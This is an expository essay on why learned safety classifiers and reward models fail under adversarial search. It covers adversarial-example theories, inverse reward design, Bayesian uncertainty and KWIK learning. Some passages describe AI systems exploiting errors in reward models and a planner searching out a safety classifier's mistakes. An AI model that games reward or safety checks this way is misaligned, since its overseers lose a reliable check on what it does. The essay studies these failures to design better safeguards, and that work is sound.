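The classifier failed in two ways, which call for different remedies. A story may describe a danger that will strike when a timer runs out, then say only that time ran out. A classifier that misses the injury here has not understood the scene. In other cases the text stated the injury outright, so the classifier seems to have learned the wrong boundary. Astral Codex Ten expects more capable models to solve the first problem by themselves, but not necessarily the second. Ziegler and colleagues, whose classifier had only 304 million parameters, likewise expected a larger one to do much better but not to change the basic situation. For later work, Redwood Research proposed studying harms that only a skilled system can cause, so that failures of understanding would not obscure the results.

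### Why rare mistakes can be easy to find

An average error rate weights each mistake by how often it occurs, so a classifier can have a low average error rate and still fail often on inputs chosen to fool it. A simple linear classifier shows how large the difference between these two error rates can be.

Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 numbers, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and accepts the input if the total is above zero. One input scores −2, so the classifier rejects it. Someone then changes every number in that input by 0.05, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, so all 10,000 changes add 5. The score rises to 3, and the classifier accepts the input. If the numbers are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, a person might not notice any difference.

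Random changes of the same size almost cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, the standard deviation of the total shift is √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05. The score has to rise by 2, which is 40 standard deviations and has a probability below one in 10^347. A tester who tried only random changes would conclude that the classifier was stable near this input.

The gap between the worst-case shift and the typical random shift widens with the number of inputs, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to that number and the random shift grows only with its square root. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same changes could raise the score by at most 0.05, too little to matter. A stricter threshold could refuse everything that someone could push above zero from below, but the classifier would then have to accept only scores above 5, and it would refuse anything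 harmless that scores between 0 and 5.

A story classifier is not linear, and replacing a word is unlike making a tiny change in brightness, but a short passage still allows a huge number of word combinations, and ordinary authors write very few of them. The test on 100,033 examples measured how the classifier handles what authors usually write, while the contractors could choose any of the combinations that authors don't usually write.

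### Rival explanations

The linear example follows an early explanation of adversarial examples in image classifiers. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed in 2015 that neural networks are fooled because they behave almost linearly, so many small changes add up. The main problem with this explanation is that attacks that adjust an image in many small steps work better than attacks that take one large step. If a network were nearly linear around an image, the best direction would hardly change along the way, and a single step would work almost as well.

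In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation. Images contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the right label, even on new photographs from the same source. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. Changing such a pattern changes the evidence the network relies on, even though the picture looks the same to a person. On this view, the network has learned something true about its data, and its mistake is to use features that people don't think should count. The network that relied on the words in HappyFaces made a similar mistake, except that people could see the words.

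The two explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how 10,000 small weights can add up to a large error, and predictive patterns explain why training would produce those weights. But they suggest different remedies. A different kind of network might fix the problem if near-linearity were the only cause. If the patterns are predictive, more photographs from the same source will contain the same patterns, so somebody has to add information to the training about which features people use.

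A more recent proposal, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is that superposition causes adversarial examples, though the paper notes that no explanation is widely accepted. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. A common image classifier, for example, distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that this interference does little harm with natural inputs because most features are inactive at any one time, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose 200 other features each add 0.05 to the network's reading of "cat" when active. A photograph that activates three of them raises the reading by only 0.15, but an input that activates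 all 200 raises it by 10.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this proposal with the one about predictive patterns. Adversarial training makes a network stop using patterns that are easy to disturb, so it stores fewer features and they overlap less. On average, the features it dropped had interfered with others more than the ones it kept.

The explanation from Salvatore and colleagues starts with the size of the accepted region. They collected images that a network assigned to a category with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many directions those images varied in. Their measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. It equals 1 if the images vary in a single direction and the total number of directions if they vary equally in all of them.

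For small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, real pictures of one category scored about 10, and the images an ordinary network accepted scored about 3,060. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is usually enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had accepted regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence against the account based on predictive patterns, because the whole region shrinks instead of losing a few features. The link between smaller regions and resistance is only a correlation, though, and adversarial training could produce both without one causing the other.

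### Robust image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are the best-studied case, because researchers can limit each change to an amount that people barely see and then measure how often a classifier is still right. On the small photographs, an ordinary network that was right 94.8% of the time scored 0% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. One of the most resistant of the 18 networks scored 71%. Scores under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack might fool a network on more images than the standard ones did.

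Larger photographs in 1,000 categories are harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading adversarially trained classifiers, using attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The best correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs and 62.3% of attacked ones. The weakest scored 71.0% and 42.2%. Progress on the main public ranking also seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy classifiers lose when they are made resistant to attack, counts 98 models in the ranking's best-known category for small photographs, the newest from 2024.

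A classifier that resists small changes can still draw its boundary in a different place than people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the four classifiers confidently put into different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. The classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other people who saw the same picture matched them about 86% of the time.

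The design guaranteed that the four scores would average 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. Even when all ten people agreed about a picture, each classifier matched them only about half the time.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The most attack-resistant of the 17 did not agree with people any more than the others did. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a classifier's outputs only within a small distance of the training photographs. It does not directly constrain the boundary farther away, where a classifier of unprecedented futures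 would have to work.

### The dispute over faces

These failures bear on a disagreement about whether AI systems can learn what people value. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part of it could ruin the result. For instance, an AI whose goals lacked an aversion to boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses, because a model learns the features its examples share, even if nobody lists them. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake by leaving out boredom. Nearly all the portraits on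 a well-known website of generated faces look normal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. The remaining errors should shrink with more data, and they need not reach zero, because people's values already differ.

Critics answered that if someone asked a face classifier for the image it scores highest, the result might not look human at all. A defender of Grace's argument objected that nobody uses a face generator that way, and that its most typical output is an ordinary face. The critics replied that a planner behaves more like a writer who wants to produce the best essay, not the most typical one.

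Much of this disagreement comes from comparing sampling from a generator with maximising a classifier's score. Sampling returns each kind of image about in proportion to its probability under the distribution the generator has learned, while maximising returns the highest-scoring image, however rare it is. If the classifier scores some meaningless pattern above every real face, a perfect search will return that pattern every time, even if the generator almost never produces it.

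A generator's single most probable output can differ from its typical outputs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. One critic suggested that the most probable essay might likewise be a single word repeated to the end. So the normal face at the centre of a generator's range doesn't show that the most probable output is always sensible, and it shows even less about the input a classifier scores highest.

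The experiments support the critics' view of unrestricted searches. Salvatore and colleagues began with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. With ordinary networks, the result still looked like noise to people. The most robust networks produced a few recognisable dogs, horses and deer, so adversarial training had brought the images they accepted somewhat closer to what people mean by those words. The searches stopped at 90% confidence, and a search for the highest score could give different results.

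A designer might combine the two operations by searching only among a generator's outputs. Reznik and colleagues did this, and their pictures contained object-like forms that people classified consistently. The restriction kept out meaningless noise, but the classifier's labels still differed from people's, because even a good generator can produce unusual combinations when a search targets them.

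Redwood's filter sampled sentences from a model that mostly wrote ordinary fan fiction and took the first one its classifier accepted. It failed about three times in 100,000. The same classifier failed within minutes when people searched for text that it would wrongly accept. Grace's argument gives some reason to trust a learned concept on ordinary samples, but much less when it faces a search for its mistakes, as it would if it were the only check on a strong planner.

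Another reply on Grace's side is that a system need not search for whatever scores highest under its own concepts. People want friends, but they don't look for the being that would most strongly trigger their sense of recognising a friend. This is a reasonable point about planner design, and it fits the case for searching less hard. But it doesn't make the classifier any better if a planner does search for whatever it scores highest.

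People are also better at judging faces than futures. Almost anyone can spot a deformed face, so people can label faces correctly and catch a generator's errors. They are much less reliable at recognising a good world or a safe plan, and a model that learned perfectly from their labels would also learn their mistakes.

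## Terrain missing from the examples: Bayesian inference about what the designer meant

A designer can describe a goal correctly for every situation they have in mind and still leave out one that matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer writes a reward function for these three kinds of terrain and checks it on maps that contain nothing else. When the robot is then used somewhere with lava, it drives straight through because the engineer didn't think to penalise lava.

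"Inverse Reward Design" treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the engineer could have meant either. A robot that knows which maps the engineer had in mind can work this out and be careful around lava.

### From the stated reward to the intended one

The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of dirt cells it crosses. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote down and *w* the weights they really want. Let φ(*w̃*) be the average features of the paths a robot would take on the training map if it followed *w̃*. The method assumes that the designer writes down *w̃* with probability

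P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·φ(*w̃*))

Designers therefore tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training map, where "good" means good by their real standards. The number β measures how reliably they do so, and at β = 0 they choose at random. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ(*w̃*)) / *Z*(*w*)

where *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ(*w*′)) over every reward *w*′ the designer could have written. An exact sum is usually out of reach, because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of the alternatives or use an approximation that treats the stated reward like a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

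Suppose the designer had only two rewards to choose from, one that sends the robot along 8 cells of dirt and one that sends it across 4 cells of grass, and chose the first. One hypothesis is that dirt is worth −1 per cell and grass −3, which makes the dirt path worth −8 and the grass path −12. Another is that both are worth −1 per cell, which makes the grass path better, at −4. With β = 0.5, the designer would choose the first reward with a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. With equal priors, the posterior probability that grass is worse than dirt is therefore 0.88.

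We can split the first hypothesis into two versions, one where lava is worth 0 and one where it is worth −100. Neither path crosses lava, so both versions give the designer's choice a probability of 0.88. The evidence favours neither version, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior.

Like the size principle, this inference relies on an assumption about how people produced the evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the learner has to know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how the robot would act on each.

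### Planning for the worst case

A posterior doesn't keep a robot out of lava by itself. If the robot maximises expected reward, it behaves as though each weight were exactly its posterior mean, and an unknown lava weight with a mean of zero has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights *w*ᵢ from the posterior and choose the path ξ that does best under the least favourable draw:

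ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ *w*ᵢ·φ(ξ)

Suppose in this example that dirt is worth −1 per cell and the prior for lava is uniform between −10 and 10. A detour crosses 8 dirt cells and is worth −8. The direct route crosses 4 dirt cells and one lava cell, so its expected reward is −4, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. The cautious robot takes the detour if any of its draws puts lava below −4. With ten draws, there is about a 3% chance that none does.

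The width of the prior matters more than the number of draws. If the prior for lava ran only from −3 to 3, the direct route would be worth at least −7 under any draw, so the cautious robot would cross the lava too. The engineer's reward affects this choice only through the penalty for dirt.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose one action scores 10 and 1 under two sampled rewards, and another scores 2 under both. The second action has the better worst case. If we measure scores relative to the first action, they become 0 and 0 for the first and −8 and 1 for the second, so the first now has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features of the robot's behaviour in training. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path, because then no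 single sampled reward has to give a low score to every kind of terrain.

The experiments used simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava made up 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Another test used two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. Some new cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

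In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, the method still worked well. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. A classifier with only those three categories has to put lava in one of them, and the robot may then plan a route across lava labeled as a target.

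No human designers took part, so the experiments do not test the assumption about how people choose rewards. The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Designers can also supply more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them into one posterior. If one environment contains lava, its reward gives evidence of how bad lava is. But the robot in that paper plans with the posterior mean, so it would value terrain missing from every environment at its prior mean and take no extra caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) goes back to cautious planning,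 preferring actions whose rewards vary little across the posterior.

### Why the posterior repeats the prior

The lava weight is one case of a general result. Let *v* be the weight on a feature that was zero in every example, *u* all the other weights, and *D* the labels. The labels have the same probability whatever *v* is, so if the prior treats *v* as independent of *u*, then

P(*u*, *v* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *u*) P(*u*) P(*v*)

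The posterior on *v* is still equal to the prior, P(*v*), and more labels of the same kind will not change it. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves this for weights in the first layer of a neural network.

A feature that had the same nonzero value in every example leaves a similar gap. If that value was 1, the score always includes the sum of the feature's weight and the constant term, so the labels can determine the sum but not how it is split between them. If the two have independent normal priors of equal variance, the posterior distribution of their difference is the same as the prior.

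For example, suppose a classifier gives a future a score of 3 based on its known features, and a score *s* means a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*s*) that the future is acceptable. The future also has a feature that was zero in every example and now has the value 10. The weight on this feature has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds a point estimate, a single best value for each weight. Since the weight for the unseen terrain did not reduce training errors, the penalty pushes it to zero. The score stays at 3, so the probability is 0.95.

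A Bayesian learner averages over all the values the weight could have. The score then has mean 3 and variance 10² × 1 = 100. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses a standard approximation that divides the mean score by √(1 + π × variance/8). The result is 3/6.35 = 0.47, which gives a probability of about 0.62. This makes sense because the score is positive whenever the weight is above −0.3, and about 62% of the prior lies there.

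| Value of the unseen feature | Point estimate | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

A classifier that requires a probability of 0.9 would accept this future on the point estimate but reject it on the average. With a threshold of one half, it would accept the future either way. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that under this approximation, averaging never moves a probability across one half. They count this as an advantage because it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but it also means that averaging adds protection only if the classifier requires a probability above one half or can abstain. Averaging also raises the probability assigned to rejected futures. If the known features gave a score of −3, it would rise from 0.05 to 0.38.

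### When it is better to ignore the new feature

Uncertainty about the unseen feature saves the robot in the lava example, but in image recognition it can make predictions much worse. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a computationally intensive sampling method to get close to the true posterior of modern networks. The Bayesian networks beat ordinary ones on images like those in the training data but did surprisingly badly on images that differed from them. Izmailov and colleagues set out to explain why. On small colour photographs, one Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a point estimate, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the point estimate.

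The simplest example is images of handwritten digits, whose corners are always black. Those pixels have a value of zero, so the weights on them keep their prior distribution during training. If noise lights up the corners of a new image, a Bayesian network multiplies it by weights drawn from that prior and passes the result to later layers. In a network with point estimates, training has set those weights near zero, so the noise has little effect.

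In a linear model, positive and negative random weights cancel in the average score, which is why Izmailov and colleagues find that linear models mostly escape the problem. Most neural networks, however, contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If an unseen feature has the value 10 and a random weight with variance 1, the average input to such a unit is 0, but its average output is about 4. This extra signal can outweigh the signal from the digit.

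Black corners are the most obvious case, but any linear combination of pixels that stays constant across the training images leaves a direction in which the weights keep their prior. In networks that scan an image patch by patch, such as the one tested on pixelated photographs, the relevant patterns are those within each patch. Noise tends to break these patterns, and the Bayesian networks did worst on it. They did better on digits that were shifted or rotated, changes that tend to preserve the patterns.

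Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. This improved accuracy considerably, although the Bayesian network still trailed the point estimate on some changes, such as altered contrast. The same prior would be dangerous for the robot. The lava feature never varied in training, so the prior would keep its weight close to zero, and even the cautious planner would treat lava as harmless.

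The labels cannot show whether an unseen feature is more like a noisy corner or more like lava, so someone has to put that knowledge into the prior. Being unsure is also much less of a handicap for a robot that can stop or ask than it was for the networks in the image tests, which were scored on correct answers and got no credit for abstaining on images they could not classify.

Like a single point estimate, ensembles of ordinary networks did well on the corrupted images because the penalty on large weights had pushed their unused weights toward zero. With those weights near zero, every member would also ignore lava, so the members would agree about it. Without the penalty, the unused weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members might disagree.

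### How ordinary networks extrapolate

Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks with point estimates, and researchers have reported two different patterns in how these networks behave far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident.

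A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A ray from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it, so from then on the gap between the scores of any two categories changes at a constant rate. If there are two categories and the gap grows, confidence rises toward 100% with distance, without any new evidence to justify it. The confidence is 62% at a gap of 0.5, 99.3% at a gap of 5, and 99.995% at a gap of 10.

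Hein and colleagues checked this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident in its classification. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs. Most of the resulting inputs had pixel values outside the valid range for images, but after the researchers clipped them back into range, almost all still got a confidence above 95%.

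A Gaussian distribution over the weights limits this growth, and Kristiadi and colleagues show that applying one to just the last layer is enough. The limit can still be high. If a feature's weight has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, confidence along that feature levels off at about 96%. A last-layer posterior also can't represent uncertainty about information that earlier layers have discarded.

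Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by new users. The outputs drifted toward a constant that was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each category in the training labels.

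Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Training makes these layers respond to a few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input tends to produce signals in other directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given how each group moved away from the data. Hein and colleagues moved ever further along a straight line, so even a weak signal in a direction the network responds to eventually became huge. Kang and colleagues mostly used natural changes and corruptions, which scatter the signal. The results even overlap. One of the networks in the 2018 paper had an average confidence of 95% on the kind of photograph it was trained on and 83% on noise, which is only a small part of the way down to the 10% of a pure guess among ten categories.

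Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the internal signals grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. They suggest that the search for a fooling image pushes it into the directions the network responds to. A planner's search for high-scoring futures might do the same, so a classifier with low confidence on random novelty could still have high confidence on whatever the planner finds. Speckled noise on portraits also made a network predict higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

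Designers can use this drift where it occurs. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer: 1 for naming the right one of ten categories, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given category is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift to the average will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became stranger. A standard classifier, whose training examples never had abstaining as the right answer, almost never abstained.

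A classifier's default for strange futures depends on the share of training futures that people labelled acceptable. If they labelled 90% acceptable, the output for a very strange future would tend toward 90%. The classifier would accept such futures unless a false acceptance were more than nine times as bad as a false refusal. Safe examples are usually much easier to collect than unsafe ones, so this default could easily be wrong.

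Training a network to be unsure about random noise does not necessarily make it unsure about photographs of unfamiliar kinds of objects. Hein and colleagues tried this training for the colour photographs, searching for the noise that the network was most confident about. Average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, but on photographs of objects from other categories it stayed at 76%.

### Reward models that report their uncertainty

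Similar methods now exist for reward models. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Some reward models predict a spread of rewards for each response, which captures disagreement among the people who labeled the data. Bayesian reward models keep a posterior over their weights, which captures uncertainty that the labels don't resolve, such as the uncertainty about the lava weight.

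*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to recover the reward a language model seems to follow. The variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with an input's distance from the training data. The paper concludes that the model reliably flags inputs on which its reward can't be trusted. But in the classifier worked out above, the variance is by construction the square of the unseen feature's value, whether or not that feature matters. So a high correlation with distance is good evidence that a model detects unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence about how wrong its rewards for them are.

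A second result in the paper is closer to a practical test. Training a language model on the mean of the final posterior, after five rounds of evidence, worked well. With the posterior from the first round, training was unstable, and the model exploited errors in the reward and produced more toxic text. The mean does not show how uncertain it is, which is also the problem for the robot that maximises expected reward.

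*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward when the reward model is uncertain, which discourages the language model from drifting toward responses the reward model can't score reliably. This significantly reduced reward hacking. The reward model fits its reward distributions by maximum likelihood and has no posterior over its weights, so it isn't strictly Bayesian.

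### Borrowing a prior from a pretrained model

If the prior determines what happens with unseen features, it should contain as much knowledge as possible. In the worked example, a prior centred on −1 instead of 0 would lower the probability of acceptance from 0.62 to 0.25. A language model might supply such a prior, because it was trained on a large share of human writing, including a good deal about lava.

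Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, built a robot system along these lines that estimates how close a carried object may safely come to other objects. The prior comes from ChatGPT 5, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). A small network learned the likelihood from seven videos of a person carrying objects around other objects. None of the videos showed anything dangerous. An image model matches the camera image to the rated objects.

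Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | closer than *d*) = P(closer than *d* | safe) × P(safe) / P(closer than *d*)

where every term also depends on the pair of objects. The videos supply the first factor and the ratings supply the second. The denominator would require examples of unsafe behaviour, so Chen and colleagues assume that it depends only on the distance and not on the objects. They can then drop it and still rank pairs of objects at a given distance. The product is a relative score, which shouldn't be read as a probability of harm.

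Say the ratings give a pair a 0.2 chance of being safe, and 30% of the safe distances predicted for that pair are under 20 centimetres. The score at 20 centimetres is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. In one experiment, the robot's planner required a score of at least 0.1, so it would keep the two objects further apart. The full system raises low ratings somewhat as distance increases, because a rating of zero would otherwise forbid the pair at any distance.

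The system gave sensible ratings to scenes with a box cutter, a keyboard and an umbrella, none of which appeared in the videos. For each of 16 robot tasks, 14 people ranked four paths by how risky they looked. The system's path came first in 134 of 224 rankings, a human operator's in 62, and those of two learned controllers in 14 and 13. The learned controllers had only about 30 demonstrations to learn from and no access to ChatGPT's ratings, so the comparison mostly shows how much a good prior helps when examples are scarce.

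The result also depends on what the language model's training text covers. People have often written about the dangers of knives near people and water near laptops, but they may have written nothing relevant to an unprecedented future. A rating from 1 to 5 does not show whether it is based on many accounts or on a guess. In addition, the raters judged how risky the paths looked, which may differ from how risky they were.

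### When none of the hypotheses is right

This inference helps only if one of the robot's hypotheses is close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue expresses what the designer wants, so the posterior would only distribute probability among wrong hypotheses.

Bayesian inference may put great confidence in a hypothesis that explains the evidence badly. Suppose a person's demonstration has a probability of 0.001 under one hypothesis and 0.0001 under another. Both explain it badly, but with equal priors the first gets a posterior of 91%, because the two posteriors have to add up to one and the calculation doesn't measure whether either explanation is any good.

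*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds that question to the inference. The robot assumes that a person with objective θ chooses a movement *m* with probability proportional to exp(−β *C*_θ(*m*)), where *C*_θ(*m*) is the cost of the movement under θ. Other methods fix β in advance, but this one infers it together with θ. The inferred β is high if some objective explains the person's movements well and low if none does, in which case the robot treats the movements as almost random.

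In the example with two bad hypotheses, this is roughly like adding a third, that the person moved at random. If the demonstration has a probability of 0.01 under this third hypothesis, the hypothesis gets a posterior of 90%, and the one that was previously most probable drops to 9%. The robot then has a reason to stop learning from the demonstration and ask for help.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. When the researchers told people to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right objective. When the researchers told people to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every objective.

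But after a change of starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The same problem arose with the smiling faces and the words, but here the robot's list didn't include the right concept. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the person had ignored the laptop in the others.

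People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. Someone who turns a tilted cup upright may accidentally lower the arm slightly, and a robot with no feature for the cup's angle would ordinarily conclude that the person wanted the arm lower. The new method compares each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The push that turned the cup was much harder than needed to lower the arm, so the robot takes it as a sign that the person meant something else and learns little from it. In a study with 12 people, this method significantly reduced the robot's errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no difference when the robot had it. The robot still did not learn to hold the cup upright.

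Low confidence can reveal a missing feature only if people's behaviour in the examples depended on that feature. The engineer's reward fits the lava-free maps perfectly, so a robot with no concept of lava would be highly confident in its hypotheses up to the edge of the lava.

A richer set of hypotheses is more likely to include the right one, and learners with unlimited hypotheses are the extreme case. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some wrong hypothesis will usually explain a few demonstrations well. They expect that detecting the missing feature would take many more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

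## Bayesian learners that hold back when their hypotheses disagree

A learner with several hypotheses needs a policy for cases where they disagree. The strictest policy is to give a verdict only when all the hypotheses that fit the labels agree, and otherwise to ask. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this as a standard called KWIK learning, after the title of their paper, *Knows What It Knows*.

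In KWIK learning, an opponent picks the true rule from a set of hypotheses known to the learner, then presents cases in any order. For each case, the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it sees the label. One wrong answer fails the run. A KWIK learner keeps the chance of failure below a chosen limit and says "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Both limits hold whatever cases the opponent picks, so new cases need not resemble old ones.

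### Asking until one rule is left

If the set is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple algorithm meets the standard:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels so far.
2. When a case arrives, work out the verdict of each remaining hypothesis.
3. If the verdicts agree, give that answer.
4. If they differ, ask for the label and drop every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Suppose a household robot has four hypotheses about when it may vacuum: during the day, when everyone is awake, only when both are true, or always.

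| Case | By day | Everyone awake | Both | Always | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, everyone awake | yes | yes | yes | yes | Vacuums |
| Night, someone asleep | no | no | no | yes | Asks, is told "no", drops "always" |
| Day, someone napping | yes | no | no | – | Asks, is told "no", drops "by day" |
| Night, everyone awake | – | yes | no | – | Asks, is told "yes", drops "both" |

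After three questions only "everyone awake" is left, and the robot never asks again. If the nap had come before the first night, one answer would have eliminated both "by day" and "always", and two questions would have been enough.

In the general case, the true rule fits every label, so it always remains in the set. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, their answer is the true rule's answer, so the learner makes no mistakes. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the learner asks for the label and eliminates at least one hypothesis. A set of *N* hypotheses therefore leads to at most *N* − 1 questions.

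In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one patron who starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to assign the roles of instigator and peacemaker, so the bar's owner needs at most 379 questions to predict every fight.

The proof assumes that the true rule is in the set. Suppose the household also objects to vacuuming while someone is on the phone. On an afternoon when everyone is awake and someone is on the phone, all four hypotheses accept vacuuming, so the robot vacuums without asking. The robot can discover that the true rule is missing from its set only if later labels eliminate every hypothesis.

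Including every possible rule would satisfy the assumption but make the method useless. With all the rules for ten yes/no features, the remaining hypotheses split evenly on any unlabelled world, so the learner has to ask about all 1,024 possible worlds.

A learner can need few questions even with infinitely many hypotheses, if they are closely related. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then by subtraction one with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, but one with (0, 0, 1) could cost anything. An ordinary regression might fit the weights (1, 1, 1), and the agent in the paper's example would then keep taking a route that costs 13 when another costs 12. A KWIK learner would instead ask about (0, 0, 1), because the known costs don't determine it. With *d* features, it needs at most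 *d* questions. If it had trained only on maps without lava, it would ask about the weight on lava.

### The price of never guessing

The learner asks more often when labels are noisy. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves a limit on how often it asks when its *K* hypotheses give probabilities instead of definite answers. The limit is proportional to (*K*/ε²) ln(*K*/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 hypotheses, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, that expression is more than a million.

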